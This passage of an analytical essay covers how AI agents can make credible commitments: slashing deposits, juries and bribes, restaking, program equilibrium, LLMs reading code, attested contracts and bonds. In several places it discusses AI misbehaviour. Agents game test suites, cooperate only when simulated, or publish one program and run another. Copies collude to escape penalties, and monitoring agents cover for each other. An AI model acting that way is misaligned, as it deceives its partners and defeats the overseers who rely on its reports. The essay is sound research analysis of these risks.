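Ethereum's official guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, lists three offenses for which a validator loses part of its deposit: signing two different blocks for the same slot (a 12-second turn), casting two conflicting votes for the same position in the ledger, and casting a vote that "surrounds" another of its votes, which in effect tries to change history. As eth2book's *Slashing* points out, in each case the validator contradicts something it has already told the network.

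This makes the offenses very easy to prove. A validator signs every message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so two contradictory messages signed with the same key are complete proof. In Ethereum's *Electra* specification, the evidence against a validator that voted twice consists of the two votes. One honest observer who saw both messages can expose the validator, and nobody can frame it without its key. In the deposit formula, *q* is therefore close to 1, and *f* is close to zero for a validator that guards its key and runs it in only one place.

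A validator that sends no messages leaves no such evidence. It may be sabotaging the network, or its computer may have crashed. Ethereum therefore penalizes absence much less. A validator that misses a vote loses at most about as much as it would have earned by voting, and one that fails to propose a block loses only the reward. The penalties become severe only if so many validators are absent that the network can't finalize new blocks. The absent validators' deposits then shrink until the remaining validators hold the two-thirds majority they need.

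#### How the penalties grow

A slashed Ethereum validator loses money in several steps, the first of which is immediate. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* gives this first penalty for a validator with 32 ETH as 0.25 ETH originally, then 0.5, then 1, and about 0.0078 since the Pectra upgrade of 2025. The penalty is now 1/4,096 of the validator's balance.

The validator then has to wait 36 days to leave, and Ethereum charges it throughout as if it were missing its votes. eth2book puts the charge for this period at up to 0.083 ETH when there are 500,000 validators. The charge falls as the total stake rises, and at the current total it is about 0.05 ETH, several times the first penalty.

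On day 18 comes a further penalty that depends on how many others were slashed. If *B* is the validator's balance, *S* is the total balance of validators slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing, and *T* is the total of all active balances, the penalty is

3*SB*/*T*,

up to a maximum of *B*. For a validator with 32 ETH, this gives the following amounts.

| Share of all stake slashed in the same period | Penalty on day 18 |
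|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* calculates a penalty of only 0.00009 ETH for a small validator slashed alone. But an attacker who wants the network to finalize two conflicting versions of the ledger needs about a third of the stake to vote for both. At the current total stake, such an attack would cost about 14.6 million ETH.

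In notes on changing the penalties, mikeneuder describes slashing as a credible threat that should be severe for critical attacks but should not discourage operators from useful changes such as merging their validators. Pectra allowed a single validator to hold up to 2,048 ETH. A validator of that size now loses 0.5 ETH at once for an isolated mistake, whereas it would have lost 64 ETH under the old rule. The next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, had no date for Ethereum's main network as of late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026), so the Pectra amounts still apply.

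#### Who has been slashed

Slashing is rare. Unlock Blockchain counted fewer than 500 cases among 1.2 million validators from the system's launch in 2020 to September 2025. Nearly all seem to have been accidents. eth2book attributes every case it could trace, except one, to operators who ran the same keys on two machines at once, perhaps to keep one always online. The two machines then signed different votes. The exception was a deliberate attack on a service that supplies validators with blocks.

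The same mistake caused a larger incident on September 10, 2025. According to SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025), the staking company Ankr started a second copy of 39 validators during maintenance, and all 39 were slashed. Their first penalties totaled about 0.3 ETH, but would have totaled 39 ETH under the rules before Pectra.

This record is consistent with deposits deterring attacks, but it would look the same if nobody had wanted to attack. It also shows that two signatures prove what a validator signed but not why. The day-18 penalty partly makes up for this because it rests on the assumption that isolated offenses are mistakes and simultaneous ones may be attacks. That assumption would be much less safe for AI agents, because thousands of them may run on the same model and a faulty update could make them all break their promises on the same day. A penalty modeled on Ethereum's would then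 be at its harshest even though the cause was an accident.

### Who decides that a promise was broken

Most promises require more than not contradicting oneself. If A sends B a dataset and B complains that it is worthless, a pair of signatures cannot settle the dispute. A's signature on the file proves that A sent it, but someone still has to look at the data and decide whether it is what A promised.

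Sometimes the agents can rewrite the promise so that a program can check it. "Pay 50 by Friday" is easy to check on a public ledger, and "deliver software that passes these 200 tests" is almost as easy. But the agent then has a reason to satisfy the tests instead of the client, for example by writing software that works only on those 200 cases. If a program can't check the promise, somebody has to judge whether it was kept.

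The cheapest judge is often the marketplace where the agents met. It can read their messages and hold their deposits, and unlike most agents, it has a reputation to protect. But it may favor its largest customers. It should not keep the deposits it seizes, because it would then profit from every guilty verdict.

Agents that do not trust any one judge could use a jury whose members put down deposits. On services such as Kleros, people lock up tokens for a chance to serve as jurors. Those who vote with the majority earn a fee, and those who vote against it lose some of their tokens. Nobody checks the verdict against the truth, so each juror tries to vote as the others will. That usually means voting for the truth, because it is the answer jurors most expect each other to choose. This works best when the answer is obvious. If judging a dataset takes a day of expert work, jurors do better to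 guess what a hurried juror would conclude.

A jury of this kind is also vulnerable to a bribe that costs nothing, which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, described in 2015. Suppose a juror gets 1 for voting with the majority and 0 otherwise. A has cheated, and promises 1.5 to any juror who votes "not guilty" and is in the minority.

| | Most others vote "guilty" | Most others vote "not guilty" |
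|---|---|---|
| Juror votes "guilty" | 1 | 0 |
| Juror votes "not guilty" | 1.5 | 1 |

Each juror now does better by voting "not guilty" whatever the others do. They all vote that way, so nobody is in the minority and A pays nothing. A needs only enough money to make the promise believable, and it can lock that money in a smart contract. Secret ballots make such bribes harder, as long as jurors cannot prove how they voted.

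Arbitration is slower but can deal with more complicated cases. The principals agree in a contract to accept a professional arbitrator's ruling, which courts in most countries will enforce under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention. An arbitrator can hear witnesses and ask why something happened, so arbitration should be better than a program or an anonymous jury at telling a mistake from a fraud. But arbitration needs principals that the other side can identify and sue, and its fees can easily exceed the value of a small deal.

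Fees matter even when they are modest, because someone has to bring the complaint. If complaining costs B something and the contract burns A's whole deposit, B gains nothing by complaining. A can foresee this and cheat. B therefore needs a share of the deposit, but a large share would tempt it to accuse honest partners. Suppose a complaint costs *c*, and B receives *w* if the judge finds A guilty. With *q* and *f* now standing for the chances that the judge convicts a guilty and an innocent agent, true complaints pay and false ones do not if

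*c*/*q* < *w* < *c*/*f*.

If *c* is 0.2, *q* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, B's share has to be between 0.25 and 2. The contract could give B 1 of the 2.86 and burn the rest. This is a separating condition like the one for burnt money, with the accuser's fee in place of the burn. It fails in a similar way, because a rival who wants to ruin A may be willing to pay for false complaints.

A language model could judge disputes for a few cents, which would make complaints worthwhile even in very small deals. But if the agents know which model will decide, they can test arguments on their own copy until they find one that works.

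### Bribes, insurance and stakes pledged twice

A deposit of 2.86 is large enough only if A has nothing to gain from cheating beyond what the game pays. A competitor of B might also offer A a bribe to break its promise. If the bribe is *b*, the deposit has to exceed

(2 + *b*)/(*q* − *f*).

A bribe of 10 raises the smallest sufficient deposit from 2.86 to about 17.1. B often can't know who would pay for a breach or how much, so it should treat a deposit as protection up to a certain value. An agent guarding a trade secret worth millions can't give much assurance with a deposit of a few hundred dollars.

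Insurance weakens a deposit without changing how it looks to B. Suppose an insurer has agreed to refund 80% of whatever A forfeits. A then loses only 0.57 of its 2.86 deposit. It averages about 4.5 by defecting and 2.9 by cooperating, so it defects. To have the same effect as it did without insurance, the deposit would have to be five times as large, or 14.3. Honest agents have a good reason to want insurance, because it protects them when a judge makes a mistake. Insurance that covered only mistakes would do no harm, but the insurer would have to tell mistakes from cheating, which is the same problem the judge faces. A principal can also refund its own agent's losses informally, with no policy for B to discover.

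An agent can also pledge one deposit to several partners. A deposit of 3 is enough to deter cheating in a single prisoner's dilemma if cheating is always detected. But if A pledges the same 3 to ten partners and cheats them all at once, it gains 20 and loses 3. The deposit has to exceed the total A could gain by cheating everyone at once, which is 20 with ten partners. A partner can check this only if it can see all of A's other pledges.

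Some blockchain services encourage this kind of sharing, which they call restaking. People who have locked up ether to run Ethereum can pledge it again to secure other systems, and earn extra fees for doing so. Sharing makes sense when an agent is unlikely to be able to cheat everyone at once, but it also lets one accident endanger many promises. Suppose A has pledged the same 22 to ten partners, each of whom it could cheat for a gain of 2. Its deposit is 10% larger than the 20 it could gain by cheating them all. If a software error costs it 3, it has only 19 left to lose, so it would profit by cheating all ten.

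On a network where many validators secure many services together, one such loss can lead to others. It can make an attack profitable, and that attack destroys more stake, which can leave other services without enough protection. Naveen Durvasula and Tim Roughgarden calculated a limit on the total loss in *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024). If attacks always cost at least 10% more than they could gain, a sudden loss of 0.1% of the total stake cannot lead to the loss of more than 1.1%. In general, if the margin is γ, the final loss is at most 1 + 1/γ times the initial one, so a margin of 100% would limit it to double. A larger margin requires everyone to lock up more money, which reduces the saving that made restaking attractive.

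### What people infer from a missing penalty

An agent that could post a deposit but does not may make others suspicious. *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining* (Guerra, Lavie and Turrini, 2025) reports an online experiment on a related choice, with 2,041 people in Britain. A seller and a buyer were in dispute over a defective phone. Only the seller knew whether the defect was worth 50 points or 150, though the buyer knew that 150 was twice as likely as 50. The seller made one offer to settle. If the buyer refused, they went to trial, where each side paid 30 points in costs and the seller also paid the value of the defect.

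In some groups, the seller could back the offer with a self-imposed penalty. If the buyer refused and the case went to trial, the seller would also have to give the value of the defect to a research fund. The buyer got none of this money. Unlike a deposit, which enforces a promise, the penalty supported the seller's claim to have a strong case, because it would cost a seller with a strong case 50 and one with a weak case 150.

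In theory, a seller with a strong case should offer 20 and a seller with a weak case should offer 120. Each offer equals what the buyer could get from a trial after costs. Buyers have to refuse some offers of 20, or weak sellers would make them too. Without the penalty, a weak seller who offers 20 and goes to trial loses 180, and buyers can accept 37.5% of low offers before bluffing becomes worthwhile. With the penalty, that seller would lose 330, so buyers can accept about 68%.

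Each participant played against a program, which behaved as the theory prescribes. These were the results for human buyers.

| Offer | No penalty available | Penalty available |
|---|---|---|
| 20, from a seller with a strong case | 13.9% accepted | 19.4% accepted, with the penalty attached |
| 120, from a seller with a weak case | 92% accepted | 86% accepted, with no penalty attached |

The penalty made low offers more believable, but the effect was much smaller than the theory predicts. Human sellers did not use it very skillfully. Those with strong cases attached it 31.8% of the time, and those with weak cases, who had no good reason to, did so 24% of the time. Having the option reduced the number of trials among both kinds of seller, though the buyers were programmed to respond to a penalty as the theory predicts. The option did not increase earnings for sellers with strong cases, and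 those with weak cases earned slightly less, an average of 219 points instead of 224.

The second row is more surprising. The offer was the same generous 120 in both columns, but buyers were less willing to accept it when the seller could have attached a penalty and had not. Guerra and colleagues call this signaling by omission. Refusing cost these buyers nothing on average, because they could expect the same 120 from a trial. They might have been less suspicious if refusing had meant losing a profitable deal. Still, the result is consistent with the Wrocław experiment, where second players may have interpreted an unused option to burn money as a sign of weakness.

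A marketplace that introduces voluntary deposits could therefore make things worse for honest agents that do not post one, including those that cannot afford to. It could avoid this by requiring the same deposit for every deal of a given size, since partners could then no longer judge an agent by whether it chose to post one. But a required deposit would exclude the agents with the least money, while a voluntary one would only put them at a disadvantage.

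## Commitment without spending: programs that read each other

Agents with no money to lock up can't use deposits. An AI agent can also make a promise credible by having its developer publish the program that will decide what it does. A partner can then read the program instead of inferring the agent's behavior from what it spends. Game theorists study this idea in games where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

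*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the other player's program with itself, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects.

Suppose A and B both submit this program. The files match, so both cooperate and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, and B gets at most 1. B therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does A. The two agents cooperate in a single round without burning or locking up resources, because each has made the conditional promise that Schelling thought a bargainer needed. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

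One changed character can break the arrangement. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *49* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes two people who write the program independently, one of whom types an extra space. The files don't match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A developer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to vet every entry.

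Two agents built on the same language model may look like exact copies, but each also follows its own principal's instructions. The agents will almost never match if the comparison includes those instructions, but if it leaves them out, an agent could match and still be under instructions to defect.

### What matching programs can enforce

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, a folk theorem. Some set of programs can make any outcome the players could produce, including by choosing at random, an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. Each program contains the agreed actions and a punishment for every player who might deviate. The programs carry out the agreed actions if they all match, and if one differs, the others punish its owner.

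In both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, an opponent can limit a player's payoff to 1. Programs that read each other can therefore make mutual yielding an equilibrium in chicken, with a payoff of 3 each, though it is not an equilibrium without them. If both players use a program that yields to its own copy and stands firm against everything else, a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1.

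The theorem also covers unequal agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, matching programs could have B always cooperate while A defects 60% of the time. A averages 4.2 and B only 1.2, but B would still do worse by submitting a different program. The players have to settle on one outcome before they can write matching programs.

### Cooperating with programs written differently

Barasz and colleagues replaced comparing files with searching for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as its proof rules allow no false conclusions, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

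When two FairBots meet, the outcome is less obvious because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Let *P* be the statement that both cooperate. If *P* has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and *P* will be true. Anyone can prove this by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. A proof of *P* therefore exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

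The argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages. A real program cannot search forever for a proof, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended the result to programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since checked the theory of such programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

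FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

A simpler idea is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does. But two programs of this kind would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates with a small probability *e* and otherwise copies what its opponent does against it. When two copies meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another simulation. Each simulation above it copies that choice, up to the real game, so both players always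 cooperate.

A constant defector facing this program gets 5 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise, an average of

5*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*,

which is below the 3 it could have had by cooperating if *e* is below 1/2. Occasional defection is harder to deter. An opponent that usually cooperates gains about 0.02 by defecting one percentage point more often. Oesterheld's program then defects 1 − *e* points more often, which costs the opponent about 0.03 × (1 − *e*). The opponent loses overall only if *e* is below 1/3.

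A smaller *e* protects the program better but requires more computation. If *e* is 0.01, a program that always defects averages only 1.04, but two copies of the protected program average 100 nested runs before one of them stops. That many runs take very little computation for a ten-line program but a great deal for a language model.

A program that simulates its opponent responds only to the opponent's behavior, so extra spaces in the code do no harm. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) found that Oesterheld's program and FairBot also cooperate with each other, so developers need not all choose the same design. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) proved that programs relying on simulation cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers. A more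 practical problem is that an opponent able to tell when it is being simulated can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

### Secrets revealed only to a committed partner

All these programs are designed for players who know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, studied agents that also have secrets. In their example, country 1 offers to divide a disputed territory with country 2, which can accept or go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. If it thinks this is unlikely, it will make an offer that a strong country 2 would reject, leading to a war that harms both. Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could then attack. Country 2 therefore refuses to let them in, and the countries go to war.

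Country 2 could instead commit to admitting inspectors only if country 1 has committed to a peaceful division and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for commitments of this kind. Each player's device reveals that player's secret to players with the agreed devices, and punishes anyone else without revealing it. These devices let the players reach any efficient outcome in which each expects at least what it would get under punishment. A software company for sale could use the same approach if it worried that a buyer might inspect its code and then copy it.

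Liu and Yu's salesman had to burn money because the buyer could not check his report. Here no player has to burn money, because a player can withhold its secret but cannot lie about it. This approach suits facts that an inspector can confirm, such as the contents of a dataset. It works less well for a principal's intentions, which may not be written down anywhere.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also extended Oesterheld's program to do this without requiring exact copies. Their version hides from each simulated program how deep in the chain of simulations it is, so that an opponent cannot behave well only when simulated. A player can still gain a little by deviating, because the program sometimes cooperates unconditionally. If *e* is 0.01, this gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

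Publishing a program could reveal a secret stored in it. A developer could keep the secret in a separate module, or the agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment. The copies would read each other's code and report only what the commitments allow, and the environment would erase itself if a copy tried to send out anything else.

### How well language models read programs

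People have had little success with games in which programs read each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which every program received its opponent's code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random. Language models may be better suited to the task, since they can read a program without proving anything about it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict a program's behavior from its code, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84.2% of the time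 after they replaced every name in the code with gibberish. Models made more mistakes on programs that chose at random.

This accuracy might be enough to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose readers mistake cooperators for defectors, and defectors for cooperators, 12% of the time. In a single prisoner's dilemma, programs that cooperate with whatever they read as cooperative would average about 2.87 with each other. A program that always defects would average 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48 against them. Defecting would score higher only if readers were wrong more than about 37% of the time. But nobody wrote these 239 programs to fool a reader, as a cheat would, so readers might make more mistakes about a cheat's program.

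Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote programs that played ten rounds. The programs could read each other, and each agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive where that helped.

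Agents with deceptive instructions wrote programs designed to mislead, but did not earn much more than their opponents. In an evolutionary simulation based on the results, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximized their score took over.

The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple rules that respond to the opponent's past moves, because reciprocity works without reading code when two players meet for ten rounds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about strangers who meet only once, for whom reading the other's program matters most.

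Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used a language model to rewrite an agent's program in response to its partner's code, and solved several coordination games this way. A description of a program in words may work just as well as its code. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), readers who saw only such descriptions of 100 programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted the program's move in all 755 situations sampled.

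Glass wrote nine strategies in plain language instead of code, for a game in which one player either splits a sum of money equally or takes it all. For each of the 81 ordered pairs of strategies, Claude Opus 4.6 read both and decided what the first player would do. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision for 79 of the pairs, and Claude Fable 5 for 78. The table gives the scores of five of the strategies.

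| Strategy | Score |
|---|---|
| Share with those who would share with this strategy | 59.1 |
| Share with cooperative strategies, except those that share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Always share | 48.1 |
| Always take | 40.4 |

Glass assumed that extra money matters less to a player who already has some, so in this game receiving one share made up for giving about five. When two players both use the top strategy, its logic allows them either to share with each other or to take from each other. Löb's theorem settles the equivalent question for FairBots, but here the outcome depended on the models, all of which chose to share. Because the model acted directly on each text, no player could publish one strategy and follow another.

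Real agents will often know less about each other than the agents in any of these tests did. Duclaux and colleagues modeled programs that receive only partial information about an opponent, such as what an agent might learn by questioning it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information led to more cooperation. They see this as a benefit but also a danger, because some safety methods rely on one AI agent to report another's misbehavior, and two agents that can read each other may find it easier to cover for each other.

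### Showing which program will act

An agent can publish any program at no cost, so its claim that it will run that program is cheap talk. A cheat could publish FairBot, run a program that defects, and get 5. DiGiovanni and Clifton name this as an obstacle to using their design. A still faces the original commitment problem, but now it has to make a claim about its software credible instead of a promise to cooperate.

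One solution is to let a smart contract run the program. Anyone can read the contract's code on the ledger, and if its author has given up the power to change it, that code determines what happens to the money the contract holds. This works well for a short rule such as "pay B if B has paid A". But every computer that maintains the ledger has to repeat the calculation, so running a language model this way is far too expensive. The contract also can't control anything outside the ledger.

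For larger programs, A can use specialized hardware to show B what it is running. In remote attestation, a processor signs a statement of what software it is running, using a key that its manufacturer built in. B then has to trust the manufacturer instead of A. Attestation can show that A is running a particular language model with particular instructions, but not what the model will do. Lin and colleagues point out that a neural network consists of a huge number of parameters that mean nothing to another agent. A could get around this by having its model write a short program to make the decision, and attesting to that program. B would also need to know that A has no other way to act, such as through a second agent with access to the same bank account.

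A deposit can back up a published program without special hardware. A locks up money that it loses if it does anything other than what the program prescribes. To settle a dispute, a judge runs the program again on the same inputs and compares the result with what A did. This is much easier than deciding whether a dataset is worthless, so mistakes should be rare and the deposit need not be much larger than the gain from cheating. But the judge must be able to reproduce the result, and a language model may answer differently each time unless its operator fixes the sources of randomness. B must also be able to see what A did, because if A secretly copies a confidential file, nobody will know to run the program again.

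### Checking each action instead of the agent

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a way to hold an agent to an agreement without reading its program. The two sides write their agreement in a formal language. The agent then works inside the Airlock, a sealed environment whose software both sides check by remote attestation. Before taking any action, such as making a payment, the agent must submit a proof that the action will keep to the agreement. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, but checking it is easy.

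In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000 of the family's money, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A language model rates the hotels, using a prompt both sides have approved. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. These are some of the agent's requests.

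| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected, because the hotel has no rating |
| Rate the Belvedere | Rated 5 |
| Rate the Belvedere again | Still 5, because the first rating stands |
| Rate the Aurora, then book it for €900 | Rated 8, then booked |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | Rejected, because the address is not the consulate's |
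| Collect the fee while the visa is pending | Rejected |
| Collect the fee once the visa and all three nights are secured | €300 paid without asking the family |

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the agreement's rules hold whatever the agent tries to do, provided that the proof checker and the Airlock work correctly and the descriptions of the agent's tools are accurate. The Airlock therefore does not have to detect that the agent was pursuing the commission or that the email was a fraud. The method prevents a breach instead of punishing it as a deposit does, which matters when money cannot undo the harm. Unlike a smart contract, it also covers actions that happen off a ledger, such as sending documents.

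The agreement has to capture what the two sides want, which is difficult to do in a formal language. When a formula can't express part of it, the contract relies on a judge, such as the model that rates hotels. That judge has the same weaknesses as the judges that settle disputes over deposits. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far worked out the method only for one agent under one contract.

Even this design locks up money, because the family puts the €300 in the Airlock's custody before the work starts. Otherwise the agency would have to trust the family to pay. The guarantees also fail if someone has described a tool wrongly, for instance by leaving out a booking fee. Ciliberto and colleagues want someone to be accountable for each such assumption. The developer of a booking tool, for example, could post a deposit that covers the accuracy of the tool's description, but not the behavior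 of any agent that uses it.

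## Who bears the loss when an AI agent pays

The calculations so far subtract a lost deposit from the agent's own payoff. But an AI agent usually spends someone else's money, and it may have no reason to care how much. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an engineering team that was billed $47,000 after two of its agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no budget limit and nobody was monitoring the cost, so the team's loss had no influence on the agents.

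A cost commits an agent only if the loss affects its choices. Let λ be the weight an agent gives to a dollar of lost deposit, compared with a dollar gained by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma with certain detection, a deposit *D* deters cheating only if λ*D* is more than 2.

| Weight on the loss (λ) | Smallest deposit that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 0 | None |

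The partner can see the deposit but not λ, which depends on whose money is at risk and who controls the agent.

### Three ways a loss can count

In the simplest arrangement, the principal owns the money and controls the agent. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes how a principal can delegate spending by approving a maximum amount or by using a wallet that checks each payment against rules such as a daily limit. Such a principal has reason to tell its agent to cooperate if it has posted a large enough deposit. The agent doesn't need to care about money as long as it follows instructions.

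Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that making the principal pay will not prevent all the harm AI agents cause, because the agents make decisions that no human foresees or reviews. They compare the principal to a large store, which cannot screen and watch its employees closely enough to prevent every crime. The law therefore punishes employees as well as employers. A principal that could lose a deposit has a reason to choose and supervise its agent carefully, but it still cannot supervise perfectly.

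A principal can also train or instruct an agent to conserve a budget, and then let it work unsupervised. The agent will protect a deposit if it treats a forfeit as spending. But an agent told to "keep costs under $50" may ignore a forfeit of $40, and one told to finish a job at any price will ignore a forfeit of any size. The wording of the instructions can therefore matter more than the size of the deposit.

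Finally, an agent might control its own assets. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents bid for computing power from their own wallets and pay with cryptocurrency they have earned. Forfeiting money would then limit what the agent could do next, whatever its goal. Arbel and colleagues base their argument on an AI's dependence on computing power, without which it cannot run. But money matters to such an agent only if it has something left to buy. An agent with one task to finish and no plans beyond it could readily give up its whole wallet.

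### Posting a bond or stopping the agent

The legal scholar Eric Alston argues for making agents post bonds, which are deposits that pay for harm or broken rules. According to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026), a bond affects an optimizing agent more directly than a lawsuit because the loss is immediate, follows a mechanical rule, and comes out of resources the agent controls. Alston is mainly concerned with cases where nobody can find a defendant who could pay, because the principal is anonymous, penniless or abroad, or because the harm arose from many agents interacting. He would require a bond for the credential an agent needs to trade, and would let the marketplace hold the money.

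Ye and Tan conclude that sanctions do not apply to agents built on language models, because these agents usually exist for one task and then disappear. Older theories of software agents assumed that an agent that broke a commitment could be sanctioned. Ye and Tan propose instead that an outside monitor track what an agent consumes and halt it when it exceeds its budget. Responsibility then falls on the orchestrator, the agent or program that divided up the work and set the budgets.

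When the principal controls the agent, the agent's short life makes little difference, because the principal loses the deposit even if it has already deleted the agent. Ye and Tan also place responsibility above the agent, but nobody needs to identify the principal to collect a bond. Alston's point about resources the agent controls is less relevant here, since the bond works through the principal's interests.

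A short-lived agent that conserves a budget can also respond to a bond, because the bond only has to influence a choice the agent makes while it is running. If it is instructed to return as much money as possible, it will avoid a forfeit even though it will never receive the money. Ye and Tan's objection applies much better to penalties that take effect later, such as a ban or a bad review. An agent about to shut down has nothing to lose from either, unless it is instructed to protect its operator's reputation.

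Alston's case is strongest for agents with their own assets. These agents have to last long enough to earn and spend money, so Ye and Tan's premise does not apply to them.

Alston also warns that any penalty rule becomes part of what the agent, or the process that deploys it, optimizes for. An operator might try many versions of an agent and keep those that earn the most after penalties. Some of these may be honest, but others may be good at avoiding detection. If honest agents lose their deposits 10% of the time and the remaining dishonest agents are caught 50% of the time instead of 80%, the smallest sufficient deposit rises from 2.86 to 5. Alston therefore declines to recommend an optimal bond and expects different marketplaces to need different rules.

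Halting an agent doesn't depend on what it cares about, but it comes too late for some promises. Ye and Tan's monitor receives a model's token count only after each call ends. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a single action breaks the promise, so stopping the agent afterwards doesn't help its partner.

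The method is better suited to controlling token use. Ye and Tan had pairs of agents write and review code for 70 programming problems, with and without a contract. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents under contract received both a stated budget and a stricter limit on attempts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the stated budget.

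### Copies, resets and replacements

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem of copying with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If both twins are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna might confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty all her money before a court can take it. A penalty has to fall on whoever shares the wrongdoer's goals, which is only the wrongdoer herself in the first case and both twins in the second.

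If copies of an AI agent share a goal, a fine imposed after a breach is easy to escape, because the guilty copy can send its money to another copy first. A locked deposit prevents this, but it also has to cover what the breach is worth to the whole group. Suppose a stolen file is worth 2 to each of ten copies. One copy can forfeit a deposit of 3 to get the file and share it with the other nine, so the group gains 20 in value and loses only 3.

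Resetting an agent to an earlier state erases whatever it learned from losing a deposit, but does not restore the deposit, because the ledger is not reset too. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, suggest that repeated penalties could teach operators and agents to use safer prompts and check their work. If the agent forgets each penalty, only the operator can learn from it. The operator could also learn how to cheat by resetting the agent repeatedly until it finds a method the judge misses.

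Replacement matters most for agents that own assets. An agent that expects a successor with different goals to take over its wallet has less reason to protect the balance. If it thinks it has a one-in-four chance of still controlling the wallet when the deposit comes back, and cares about the money only in that case, λ is 0.25 and the deposit has to exceed 8 instead of 2. A principal that replaces one model with another still owns the deposit, but the new model may follow the principal's instructions less faithfully. Hu and Rong recommend putting agents on probation again after a major update and requiring them to renew their stakes periodically.

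Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and every official action would need its digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have reason to share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, because any other AI might waste or steal the company's assets. Companies that shared it with the wrong AIs would eventually run out of money. If this worked, a fine on the company would reach the right group of agents however often they copied or replaced themselves. But it depends on competition eliminating badly run companies, and a company can do a lot of harm before it fails. Arbel and colleagues also think the law would have to require A-corps, because voluntary adoption would not be enough.

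### One principal behind both parties

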